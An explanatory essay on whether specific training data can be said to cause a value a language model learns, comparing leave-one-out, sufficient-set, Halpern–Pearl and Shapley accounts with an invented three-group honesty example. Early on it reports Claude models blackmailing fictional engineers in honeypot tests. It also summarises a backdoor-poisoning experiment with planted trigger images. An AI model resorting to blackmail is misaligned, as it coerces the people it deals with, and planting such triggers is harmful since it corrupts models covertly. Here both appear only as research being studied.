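# Is there a fact about which training data caused a value a model has learned?

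## What it means to say that training data caused a value

A language model's behaviour comes largely from its training data. When that behaviour is odd or dangerous, developers want to know which data are responsible. Training data attribution methods score training data by their effect on a model's behaviour. Much of this work concerns single predictions, such as the label a classifier gives to one photograph. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) is among the papers that extend it to broad patterns of behaviour, particularly unintended ones.

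Two publications from the spring of 2026 attribute a lasting disposition in models to certain training data. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models began mentioning goblins in their metaphors because training for an optional "Nerdy" personality had rewarded creature metaphors. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude models blackmailed fictional engineers in tests mainly because the models fell back on expectations about AI from the first stage of their training, most likely learned from science fiction. The question of which data caused a disposition may not always have a determinate answer, because training examples overlap, affect one another's influence and arrive in an arbitrary order.

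### From data to weights

A language model is a neural network: a very large arrangement of simple processing units with connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the usual name for the strength of a connection, which is a weight. Training consists of changing the weights. They start out random. The training program takes a small batch of examples, computes how badly the model predicts them (the loss), works out in which direction a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little that way. Then it takes the next batch. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write the simplest version of the step as

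θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ gₜ, with gₜ = Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θₜ),

where θₜ stands for the weights at step t, ηₜ for the size of the step, and ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θₜ) for the slope of the loss on example zᵢ. The sum runs over the examples in the batch. The factor wᵢ is 1 for an ordinary example, and setting it to 0 leaves the example out of training altogether.

This formula already shows much of the difficulty discussed later. It adds together the contributions of all the examples in a batch, and the finished weights contain no record of which example moved them. The slope for an example also depends on θₜ, the weights when the example comes up, and therefore on everything the model has already learned, so the same document can push the weights one way early in training and hardly at all later.

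Developers repeat the step many times, in stages. Pre-training uses an enormous amount of text and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, partly through supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores the model's own outputs. "Training data" has to include those scored outputs too, or the goblin claim would not be about data.

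A training run is one complete execution of the training process, with a fixed dataset, data order, starting weights and settings. Software makes the random choices in a run with a number generator, and the seed is the number that starts the generator, so the same seed gives the same choices. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) retrained five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open research models, with nine new seeds each. All 45 new runs used the same collection of documents and lasted about 143,000 steps. A new seed changed the starting weights and the order of the data. It also changed how the software packed documents into fixed-length sequences, so the sequences the model processed differed between seeds even though the documents were the same. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order, which lets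 an experimenter vary either alone.

Ilyas and Engstrom treat training as deterministic when the random seed and all other settings are fixed, so each dataset produces one model. If the seed varies, the same dataset can produce different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, accordingly describe a training run as a single draw from a probability distribution over trained models that depends on the dataset. A sentence such as "these stories made the model honest" can therefore be about one particular model or about what training on such stories tends to produce.

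### How to measure a learned value

A learned value is a stable disposition of a trained model to favour some outcomes or behaviour over others. This deliberately broad definition covers honesty, resistance to being shut down, and even a taste for goblins, and it does not require the model to have feelings or convictions.

To measure such a disposition, investigators specify a set of scenarios in which the model could act on the value or against it, sample many responses, and count how often the disposition shows. OpenAI counted mentions of the creatures. To test for blackmail, Kutasov and colleagues used honeypots, which are staged situations that offer the model a tempting chance to misbehave.

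A rate of this sort is an estimate. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of model behaviour by experiment, used 30 responses to measure a rate for evaluation and ten where it needed to reduce the cost of training data. If the true rate is 0.8, the standard error is about 0.07 with 30 responses and about 0.13 with ten, so a difference of 0.1 between two models could easily be noise with samples this small.

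Sampling more responses reduces the noise, but the result still depends on the choice of tests. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the tests, but still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in quite different situations. Whether training had removed the disposition depends on which scenarios count as tests of it. Kowal and colleagues instead attribute data to a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept. This avoids dependence on individual test responses, but someone still has to choose the direction. A causal claim about a value is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the value is measured, and two investigators who use different measures may reach different conclusions and both be right.

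### Whether, how much, and who could know

The two claims from 2026 mix three questions: whether some data were a cause, how much they contributed, and what anyone has been able to find out about this. OpenAI addresses the first when it writes of a "root cause". Kutasov and colleagues address the second when they write that a gap in safety training, which left the model with its pre-training habits, was "largely responsible". They address the third when they write "most likely" about science fiction.

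These questions can have different answers. A spark and the oxygen in a room both cause a fire, and few people would expect a percentage for each. Some data may likewise be a cause of a value without contributing any definite share of it. There may also be a fact about what the model would have been like without certain documents, even if nobody ever learns it because retraining costs too much. Conversely, an attribution method returns a score to several decimal places even if there is no share for the score to estimate.

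Predicting how removing training data would change a model has become easier in some settings. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the examples used to tune Gemma-2B, a small language model, and retrained it with the same seed and data order. Their predictions of the retrained model's loss on test examples had a 0.97 correlation with the actual losses, while the existing methods they compared did no better than guessing. This is a strong result, but it covers only small random deletions and their effect on loss. Even if we could perfectly predict the effect of every deletion, people could still disagree about which of the deleted examples had been causes.

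### The outcome table

The questions are easier to separate if we imagine having results instead of forecasts. The basic idea comes from *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022), which defines a function that takes any subset of the training set and gives the outcome of training a model on that subset and testing it on a chosen input. If the outcome is the rate of a learned value, the function becomes the outcome table v(S), which gives the strength of the value after training on each possible subset S of the data. Each entry can be the result for one fixed seed or the average over many.

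An item can also be a group of training examples. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on image generators, treats a whole group of training data as one item and compares the model with one trained without that group. The table is short when there are only a few groups. It has one row for each subset, or 2ⁿ rows for n groups, so three groups give eight rows and 20 give about a million.

If the table treats each training example separately, it is too large to complete. Ilyas and colleagues trained about four million small image classifiers on subsets of two datasets. One of these, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images, so its full table would have 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ rows, a number with more than 15,000 digits. They could train so many classifiers only because training a network on half of those images took 17 seconds on one graphics processor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading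 general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so even a table of eight rows would be too expensive for most purposes.

Suppose someone had retrained the model in every possible way and everyone could look up the results. The runs would cover every subset of the data, every seed and order, and every possible replacement for the missing data, with a log of each change to the weights. If two people still disagreed about whether certain documents caused the value, they would be disagreeing about what "caused" means, because there would be no evidence left to gather. This is the full-table test, and it separates disputes about training data that more retraining would settle from those it would not.

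Such a dispute can still matter to someone who wants to divide payment among the suppliers of data. They need to know each supplier's share, which can't be calculated from the table without a rule for doing so. An engineer who wants to remove a value doesn't need that rule, because the table already shows what happens when certain data are removed.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, come close to running this test on a small scale. They argue that attribution methods often rank the same training examples differently because influence depends on three choices: the behaviour one measures, the change one makes to the example, and the training process that follows the change. The usual explanation is approximation error. To check this, they used a simple classifier for pictures of clothing whose training problem has exactly one best solution, so that they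 could calculate the effects accurately instead of estimating them. The rankings still differed depending on whether they removed an example or gave it extra weight, and on whether they measured the model's raw score for an answer or its loss. The ranking from one small update was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking from letting the model reach a new optimum after a tiny reweighting.

Uncertainty about the model could not explain the disagreement in that experiment, because each ranking was a correct answer to a different question. The classifier is far simpler than a language model, and Li and colleagues do not try to say which of the questions is about causation. But their result shows that better estimation alone will not make all the methods agree.

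### An example with three groups of data

An invented example makes the remaining disagreement easier to see. A developer trains a model on a large body of ordinary text and three other groups of data. Groups A and B are documents that teach honesty in overlapping ways; A might consist of essays on why deception destroys trust, and B of case histories in which it did. Group C is a set of dialogues that ties honesty to the assistant's own conduct. The model learns to practise honesty only if it is trained on C and at least one of A and B, and having both A and B adds nothing. Without C, it can discuss honesty but does not practise it.

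The learned value is honesty, which the developer measures as the rate of honest answers under pressure in a fixed set of tests. The rate is 0.8 if the training data includes C and at least one of A and B, and 0 otherwise. Every run includes the ordinary text, so "none" means none of the three groups. The developer doesn't replace an absent group with other data.

| Special groups in the training data (S) | Strength of the value, v(S) |
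|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 0 |
| A and C | 0.8 |
| B and C | 0.8 |
| A, B and C | 0.8 |

The last row describes the developer's actual model. The example leaves out the seed and the order of the data, so each row has a single exact result. Real rates would vary from run to run and would seldom jump so cleanly from zero to 0.8. The arrangement is still plausible, since Kutasov and colleagues also trained models first on documents about good conduct and then on chat transcripts. The two sets of documents in the example contain more than enough teaching to produce the value, which is called overdetermination.

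Even with complete evidence about how this model depends on the three groups, it is unclear whether A caused its honesty. Five views differ on what would settle this. The simplest is that data caused a value if the value would have been weaker without them, which retraining with only those data removed would show. Defenders of the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, give each item a share equal to its average marginal effect over all the orders in which the items could be added to an empty dataset. Others count as causes the data whose updates produced the value during the actual training, even if other data would have had the same effect in their absence. On a contrastive view, the question has no answer until someone specifies a baseline, meaning what would replace the data in question. A fifth view is that A, B and C can all be causes of the honesty even though no part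 of the 0.8 is due to any one of them.

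## The view that a cause is data the value depended on

On the simplest account of causation, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Such claims are often hard to settle. Historians, for example, cannot rerun the summer of 1914 without the assassination in Sarajevo, and there may be no exact answer to what would have followed. But a training run with a fixed seed and fixed settings is deterministic, so there is an answer to what the model would have been like without a certain document, even if nobody has retrained it to find out.

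In *Causation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1973) turned the simple account into a theory. He says that when two events c and e both happened, e causally depends on c if e would not have happened without c. To decide whether it would have, he considers the possible worlds without c that are most similar to the actual world and asks whether e is missing from them too. He admits that similarity between worlds is vague and that this makes causation vague as well.

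For training, an experimenter can remove much of the vagueness by setting the factor wᵢ to 0 in the update formula, which removes one example and keeps every other example in its place in the order. The most similar world without that example is then one particular run that a computer could execute. Lewis also limited his theory to deterministic worlds, because he feared it could not yet deal with every kind of chance. A run with a fixed seed meets that condition.

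We have to specify the effect as carefully as the cause. Lewis points out that if Socrates had fled and a lion had eaten him, the phrase "the death of Socrates" would still have described some event, but not the death he actually died. The effect of training is ambiguous in the same way. Almost every document changes some weight slightly, so almost every document is a cause of the exact weights. A learned value is a much less specific effect and can stay the same when the weights change.

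### The leave-one-out effect

Subtracting one entry of the outcome table from another gives the leave-one-out effect of an item i. If N stands for all the items, the formula is

v(N) − v(N without i).

For the developer's model, which had all three groups in its training data, the results are:

- A: v(A, B, C) − v(B, C) = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0
- B: v(A, B, C) − v(A, C) = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0
- C: v(A, B, C) − v(A, B) = 0.8 − 0 = 0.8

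An engineer needs these numbers before deleting one group, because deleting the dialogues would end the model's honesty, while deleting only the essays would leave it unchanged. Each number is the difference between two models that a developer could build and test.

The three effects add up to 0.8, the full strength of the value, only by coincidence. If the developer had trained only on A and C, the honesty would have depended on both, so each would have had a leave-one-out effect of 0.8. The two effects would have added up to 1.6, twice the strength of the value.

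*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in medicine. Its example is a worker who smoked, handled asbestos and developed lung cancer. In the paper's figures, the risk of lung cancer is 4.51% with both exposures, 0.95% with smoking alone and 0.67% with asbestos alone. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer and the groups are otherwise comparable, the chance that this worker would have escaped cancer without smoking is (4.51 − 0.67)/4.51, or 85%, and the chance without asbestos is (4.51 − 0.95)/4.51, or 79%. Both figures can be correct even though they add up to 164%, because each is the chance that removing one exposure would have prevented the cancer, not that exposure's share of the outcome.

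### Overdetermination

The zeros for A and B are harder to accept. The model is still honest when either group is removed, but not when both are. If neither group was a cause, the model must have learned honesty from the dialogues alone, but the table shows that the dialogues alone do not produce it.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives an example of the problem, in which a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single vote changed the outcome, so by the simple test no vote caused the victory.

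More data makes this worse. Suppose that 1,000 similar documents teach a value, and that its strength after n of them is 0.8 × (1 − e^(−n/100)), which rises quickly at first and then levels off. With all 1,000 documents, the strength is almost exactly 0.8. Removing one of them lowers it by less than 0.0000004, and all 1,000 leave-one-out effects add up to less than 0.0004. No practical test could detect the effect of a single document. An investigator would need more than two trillion responses from each of the two models just to bring the standard error down to the size of the effect.

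An experiment in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) suggests that this happens in real networks. The researchers added a small random pattern to the corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, 50 from each of the ten classes, and gave those images a wrong label. The trained classifier then mislabelled nearly every test image that had the pattern. Because the researchers had planted the images themselves, they knew which ones were responsible. They ranked the training images with several attribution methods and counted how many of the 50 relevant ones came in the top 50. A method based on influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving one example slightly more or less weight, found 6% of them. A plain comparison of the network's internal representations, which does not estimate the effect of removal, found more than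 98%.

Fifty images with the same pattern can substitute for one another, so overdetermination could explain their low individual scores. Tailor and colleagues did not test whether it did. Their own method scores whole sets of examples by how much less certain the model's output would be without them, and it found all 50.

For Lewis, c is a cause of e if a chain of dependences runs from c to e, even if something else would have brought about e without c. Suppose that an earlier model wrote the dialogues in C, that it could do so only because it had learned from a collection of plays, and that the developer would otherwise have hired writers. The honesty did not depend on the plays, because the hired writers' dialogues would have worked just as well. But it depended on the dialogues, and the dialogues depended on the plays, so the plays are among its causes. Chains do not make A or B a cause,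 because the outcome table contains no intermediate event that depended on either and on which the honesty depended.

Lewis later conceded in *Causation as Influence* (2004) that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* reports that twenty years of discussion cast doubt on every simple analysis of this type. Most proposed repairs keep the idea of dependence but change the circumstances in which we look for it.

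### Removing groups

The most direct fix is to remove several items together. The effect of removing a group G is v(N) − v(N without G). For A and B together, the effect is 0.8 − v(C) = 0.8, so the honesty depended on the pair but not on either item alone.

Not everything in such a group deserves credit. Removing A, B and a cookery book eliminates the model's honesty, but removing just A and B would have been enough. Removing A and C also eliminates it, but removing just C would have been enough. The natural remedy is to count only minimal groups, whose removal would no longer eliminate the honesty if any member were left in place. The example has two minimal groups, C by itself and the pair of A and B. A, B and C each belong to one of these groups, and the cookery book belongs to neither.

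Minimal groups are hard to find. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) studies a related problem in linear regression, finding the k data points whose removal changes the fitted model most. The brute-force solution is to refit the model once for each possible set of k points, leaving that set out. The search matters because a small set can have a large effect. In earlier work cited by the paper, dropping less than 1% of the data significantly changed the results of several economic analyses.

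Many attribution methods avoid the search by scoring examples individually and removing those with the highest scores. Tailor and colleagues point out that this ignores interactions between examples. In the example, the individual scores of A and B add up to 0, so such a method would never select the pair for removal.

Tailor and colleagues compared methods of finding small critical groups, using test items that a model had classified correctly. For each item, they removed the training examples that a method identified as responsible, retrained the model from scratch and checked whether its answer had changed. If it had not, they tried a larger set. The size at which the answer changes is an upper limit on the size of the smallest critical group, since a better method might find a smaller one. No method was reliably best. Their own methods changed the most answers on a dataset of clothing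 pictures, but an existing method came very close on CIFAR-10, and a method based on influence functions tended to do better with small sets on a language task.

### Retraining language models without selected examples

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, tested whether language models depended on particular examples by removing those examples and retraining. They judged that leave-one-out retraining would take too much compute for such models, so they removed several examples at a time. They chose 20 entities from a set of factual questions and planted errors in half of the training examples for each, for instance by changing the answer Italy to Canada. The training set had 5,473 examples, including 3,000 unrelated facts. They trained three models on it and collected the test questions that a model answered with the planted error in all five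 rounds of sampling. Then they removed the ten examples per entity that an attribution method ranked highest, retrained the model and asked the same questions again.

For Llama3.1-8B, the largest of the three models, the results depended heavily on the method used to choose which examples to remove. When the examples ranked highest by a standard word search (BM25) were removed, the retrained model still gave the planted error 27.3% of the time. The rate was 1.0% when the removed examples were those that would push the weights in the direction closest to the one the test question would push them. For the smaller Pythia-1B, the rate was between 12.4% and 17.9% with every method.

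The 1.0% is surprising because the training data contained about 62 erroneous examples per entity on average, so more than 50 remained after the removal. One might expect those to preserve the error, as B preserves the honesty without A. A possible explanation is that correct answers for the same entity were just as common, so a few examples may have been enough to change which answer the model gave.

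This evidence of dependence is weaker than it first appears. Jiao and colleagues report no comparison with removing ten randomly chosen examples per entity, and they average each result over five rounds of sampling, not five separate retrainings. They also selected questions that produced the error every time before the removal, so the error rate would probably have fallen somewhat after any retraining. The differences between methods are more informative than the size of the fall.

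In another of their experiments, removing the examples that stated a fact did not do the most damage. The word search ranked 87% of the known supporting examples in its top 50 for Llama3.1-8B, while LESS, a method that compares the examples' effects on the weights, ranked only 4% there. But when they removed the ten top-ranked examples and retrained the model, it still gave the correct fact 39% of the time when the word search had chosen the examples and 29% when LESS had. Again, they did not remove random examples for comparison. If the difference is real, it supports a central claim of the dependence view, that investigators cannot tell what a model depended on just by reading the data for relevant content.

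The experiment that came closest to testing a learned value measured harmful responses. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they removed the 30 examples it flagged most strongly and retrained the model. They did this three times, each with unsafe examples from a different source. The table gives the percentage of Llama3.1-8B's responses that another language model judged harmful. Rep Sim compares internal representations, and GradSafe and Wildguard detect unsafe text.

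| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and unsafe examples | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| Ordinary examples only | 32.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |
| 30 examples removed with LESS | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |
| 30 examples removed with Rep Sim | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| 30 examples removed with GradSafe | 30.7 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| 30 examples removed with Wildguard | 27.3 | 86.0 | 58.7 |

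Removing the examples that LESS flagged lowered the rate in all three cases. The unsafe examples alone don't easily explain some of the other results. With the ToxicChat data, every removal left the model safer than one trained without any unsafe examples. With the JailbreakBench data, two of the removals made the model more harmful than leaving the unsafe examples in. Differences of ten percentage points or more may therefore come from chance variation between training runs, or from harmless examples that a method removed by mistake. There is a definite answer to what one run would have produced without 30 examples, but a single retraining with uncontrolled randomness is a poor way to find it.

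### Belonging to a sufficient set

Another way to repair the account is to start from what was enough to produce the value. The philosopher John Mackie called a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. *On the Interpretation and Use of Mediation*, a paper about statistical methods, gives a simpler version, in which a cause belongs to a bundle of conditions and there can be many such bundles.

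A fits every part of the definition. The bundle of A and C is sufficient, since v(A, C) = 0.8, but unnecessary, since B and C together are also sufficient. A is insufficient by itself, since v(A) = 0, but it is non-redundant in the bundle, since C alone gives 0. By the same reasoning, B is an INUS condition in the bundle of B and C.

C belongs to both bundles. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* describes how epidemiologists draw such bundles as pies, with one slice for each condition. The tuberculosis bacterium is a slice of every pie for tuberculosis, while other factors, such as overcrowding, can appear in some pies but not others. The dialogues are like the bacterium, and the essays and case histories are like overcrowding, so C differs from the other two groups even though all three are causes.

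The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a similar test, called NESS, which counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were all actually present and together sufficient for the result. *Questions on causality and responsibility arising from an outbreak of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, an article about a hospital infection, describes NESS as a clarification or specific instance of Mackie's idea. The developer used A, B and C, so all three pass. A fourth group that the developer considered but never used would fail, however well it might have worked.

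*Unraveling Causality*, a review of methods in epidemiology, explains why these tests and leave-one-out can disagree even when neither is wrong. Counterfactual methods are used to answer "what if?", while sufficient-cause models are used to answer "why does it happen?" The model would still have learned honesty without the essays, but they are part of one complete explanation of why it did.

Lewis had considered a definition like this before he proposed his own. One of his objections is that it cannot distinguish a genuine cause from something that would have produced the effect if another cause had not done so first. Suppose the essays had taught the model all it needed to know about honesty before the first case history appeared. B and C would still form a sufficient set, and B would still pass the test, even though it might have been only a backup.

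### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a formal definition that keeps counterfactual dependence but looks for it in altered circumstances. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews it. An investigator begins by writing the situation as equations. Let A, B and C each be 1 if that group is in the training data and 0 if it is not, and let H be 1 if the model is honest. The example becomes

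H = min(C, max(A, B)).

The maximum is 1 if at least one of A and B is present, and the minimum is 1 only if C is present as well.

Chockler and Halpern use a version of the definition from 2001. It has three conditions, which are as follows for A:

1. A was present and the model was honest.
2. In some contingency, meaning some setting of the other variables, the model is honest with A and not honest without it. The contingency must leave the honesty in place as long as A is present.
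3. A is minimal, so no part of it would satisfy the second condition by itself.

In the contingency where B is absent, H = min(1, max(1, 0)) = 1 with A and H = min(1, max(0, 0)) = 0 without A, so A is a cause. The same argument with the letters exchanged makes B a cause. C is a cause without any contingency, because the honesty depended on it in the actual case. The pair of A and B does not count as a further cause, because it is not minimal. This definition differs from group removal, which gives the pair an effect but gives none to either member.

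The definition can also handle reserves if the equations contain enough detail. In an example Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If the equations record only who threw, both throws are causes. If they also record which rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw is a cause. Equations that described the weights during training might separate A from B in the same way. Halpern accepts that something can be a cause in one model of a situation and not in another, and he regards this as an advantage because people can then argue about which model better describes the world.

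Minimal removal groups, sufficient sets and the Halpern–Pearl definition all pick out the same items if extra data never weaken the value and the equations describe only the data and the result. An item qualifies if adding it to some selection of the other data changes whether the model learns the value. The case for calling A and B causes therefore does not depend on the details of one definition and is fairly secure.

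### Too many causes

This view also counts many other things as causes. Even by the simple test, the ordinary text in the example is a cause of the honesty, because a model trained without it could hardly write a sentence. The article on the hospital infection makes the same point about septicaemia, which nobody can have without blood, although nobody calls having blood its cause. Lewis would accept that the ordinary text is a cause. His theory is about what makes something one of the causes, and he declines to explain why people single out abnormal causes, or ones they can control, as "the" cause.

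The cookery book is a more serious problem. In a real network, it would shift the weights slightly. Suppose the effect is an honesty rate of at least 0.8. A real dataset has so many subsets that some would probably produce a rate just below 0.8 without the cookery book and at least 0.8 with it. In those cases the honesty depends on the book, so the book may count as a cause under the more permissive tests. If data can also weaken a value, even a manual of fraud might raise the honesty rate when added to some odd subset. The list of causes could then include almost every document, which wouldn't help someone decide which data to inspect.

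Halpern describes a refinement that excludes contingencies less normal than what actually happened. Normality can depend on statistical frequency, moral judgements or agreed conventions. In law, a seat belt that fell short of the legal standard may count as a cause of a death, while one that met the standard and broke under extreme force does not. Someone investigating training data could likewise consider only the selections a developer might reasonably have made, such as leaving out a whole source, and ignore strange subsets in which the value depends on whether a cookery book is included.

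This gives more sensible answers, but it adds a judgement that is not in the outcome table. Halpern acknowledges that normality makes it harder to defend one causal model over another. Two people could agree on the result of every possible retraining and still disagree about which selections of data were normal.

### Degrees of responsibility

It is also possible to let the cookery book in and give it a very low score. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the item. Something that is not a cause scores 0. In the example:

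- A scores 1/2, because B would have to be absent before the honesty depended on A (k = 1).
- B scores 1/2, because A would have to be absent (k = 1).
- C scores 1, because the honesty already depended on it (k = 0).

After an 11–0 election, five other voters would have had to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. After a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters scores 1.

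If extra data never weaken the value, k + 1 is the size of the smallest minimal removal group that contains the item. A high score therefore means that deleting the item, alone or with a few others, would remove the value. Chockler and Halpern apply the same idea to faults in computer systems, where a high score identifies a component whose failure, alone or with a few others, would make the system fail. A developer who wants honesty to survive the loss of a few sources should hope that every source has a low score, while one who wants to remove a dangerous value should hope that some source has a high score.

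However, the scores are not shares, because they need not add up to 1. They add up to 2 in the example, 11/6 in the 11–0 election and 6 in the 6–5 election. Halpern says that degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all" and calls the definition naive.

The scores also change with how an investigator divides the data. If the essays were split into two halves, each able to produce the honesty on its own, the honesty would depend on B only when both halves were absent. B's score would then fall from 1/2 to 1/3, although nothing about the training had changed.

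Halpern's voting example also applies to suppliers of data. Suppose one publisher supplies 8,000 documents, another supplies 3,000, and a model needs at least 6,000 to learn a value. If each publisher must supply everything or nothing, the larger one scores 1 and the smaller one scores 0, because the smaller collection never makes a difference. If the larger publisher could have supplied only 4,000 documents, for example, the smaller one scores 1/2, because its collection would have made the difference after that one change. In Halpern's version, someone who controls a single vote still scores 1/2 when someone else controls 1,000.

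Halpern considers several other formulas. One halves the score with every change, giving 1/2ᵏ for k changes. Another weights the variables, and a third counts how many of the possible changes would make the item decisive. In the example with blocks of eight and three votes, the counting method gives the smaller block 3/8 instead of 1/2. After a 1001–0 election, each voter's score is 1/501 by the original formula and 1/2⁵⁰⁰ by the halving formula. People who disagree about which of these two formulas is better still expect the same result from any change in the votes, so even a complete table of outcomes would not show who was right.

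A number between 0 and 1 can also reflect the investigator's ignorance. Chockler and Halpern use "blame" for the expected responsibility when the facts are uncertain. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that either A or B alone would have made the model honest, and a 50% chance that both were needed. A's responsibility is 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second, so its expected responsibility is 3/4. Retraining the model without A would show whether A's responsibility is 1/2 or 1.

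Investigators need a rule for dividing joint effects if the percentages are to add up to 100. For the worker with lung cancer, Luo and colleagues assign all the responsibility to one exposure if only that one was active, and half to each if both were. With the incidence rates given earlier and a risk of 0.12% for people with neither exposure, the rule assigns 51.77% to smoking, 45.57% to asbestos and 2.66% to background causes. They say that investigators usually have to choose the rule beforehand, to suit the subject or the legal setting. A different rule could give different percentages from the same incidence rates.

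## The view that every item has a Shapley share

The best-known rule for dividing joint effects comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of how people might divide what they earn together. The economist Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. In his theory, each possible coalition of players would earn a certain amount. A player's Shapley value is the amount the player adds on joining, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join.

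Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied this rule to training data. They replaced the players with sources of data, each a single example or a whole collection, and the earnings with the performance of a model trained on those sources. The outcome table v(S) has the same form, so the rule works just as well when the outcome is the strength of a learned value.

The early papers on this idea were largely about paying people for their data. Ghorbani and Zou imagine 1,000 patients whose medical histories train a network to predict heart disease, and ask how to compensate each patient. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) describes the Shapley value as a "payoff scheme" that could distribute profits among the people who contributed data. A fair payment need not match a causal contribution, so the reasons for using the rule in a data market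 may not justify using it to explain where a model's honesty came from.

### The average over orders

Suppose the developer builds up the dataset one group at a time, retrains the model from scratch after each addition, and credits the new group with any change in the value. The credit depends on the order of the additions, so the developer tries all six orders and averages each group's credit.

| Order of addition | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
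|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C, A, B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.533 |

These are the orders in which items are added to the dataset between separate training runs, not the order in which a single run processes its examples. C gets most of the credit because in four of the six orders it is added after A or B and completes a working combination. A gets credit only when C comes first and A second.

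The general formula for the Shapley value φᵢ of an item i, when there are n items, is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other items, and |S| is the number of items in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the members of S, and no others, come before i. A makes a difference only when it is added to C alone, and the fraction for that set is 1! × 1!/3! = 1/6. A's share is therefore 0.8/6, or about 0.133.

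With 20 groups there are more than two billion billion orders, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders and average the results. They stop working through an order once the partial dataset's performance is close enough to that of the full dataset, and they give zero credit to everything later in that order.

### The four axioms

The argument for this particular average is that it follows from four general conditions, or axioms. In each of them, N stands for all the items:

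- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole effect, so Σφᵢ = v(N) − v(none).
- Symmetry: two items that always make the same difference get the same share. If v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every S that contains neither, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- Null player: an item that never makes a difference gets nothing. If v(S with i) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0.
- Linearity: if an investigator combines two measures u and v, the shares combine in the same way, so φᵢ(au + bv) = aφᵢ(u) + bφᵢ(v) for any numbers a and b.

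In the example, efficiency requires the shares to add up to 0.8, and symmetry requires A and B to get the same share. Because the honesty rate is an average over many test scenarios, linearity guarantees that an item's share of the overall rate is the average of its shares in the separate scenarios. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies all four axioms for every possible outcome table.

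Ghorbani and Zou claim a little more than this. They conclude that any rule that meets three conditions, which amount to symmetry, the null player and linearity, must be a multiple of the Shapley value. Leave-one-out is a counterexample. It meets all three conditions, though Ghorbani and Zou say it does not, and its results in the example (0, 0 and 0.8) are not a multiple of 0.133, 0.133 and 0.533. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, correctly include leave-one-out in the class of rules that satisfy every axiom except efficiency. The formal case for the Shapley value over leave-one-out therefore depends on efficiency, the requirement that the numbers add up to the total.

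### Dividing each interaction equally

The same shares can be worked out without any orders. With A, B and C again equal to 1 for a group that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the outcome table is

v = 0.8(AC + BC − ABC).

With A and C alone, only the first term counts and the value is 0.8. With all three groups, the first two terms add up to 1.6, and the third reduces the total to 0.8. Each term is an interaction, a part of the joint effect that the groups' separate effects don't account for. The first two are positive because the dialogues in C have an effect only when combined with the essays or the case histories. The third is negative because having both the essays and the case histories adds nothing over having one of them.

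The axioms determine how to divide each term. Take the term 0.8AC on its own, as if it were a complete outcome table. B never makes a difference to it, so B gets nothing. A and C are interchangeable in it, so they get equal amounts, and the amounts have to add up to 0.8. Each therefore gets 0.4. By the same reasoning, B and C get 0.4 each from the second term, and all three groups get −0.267 from the third. Linearity allows us to add up the results:

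- A: 0.4 − 0.267 = 0.133
- B: 0.4 − 0.267 = 0.133
- C: 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.267 = 0.533

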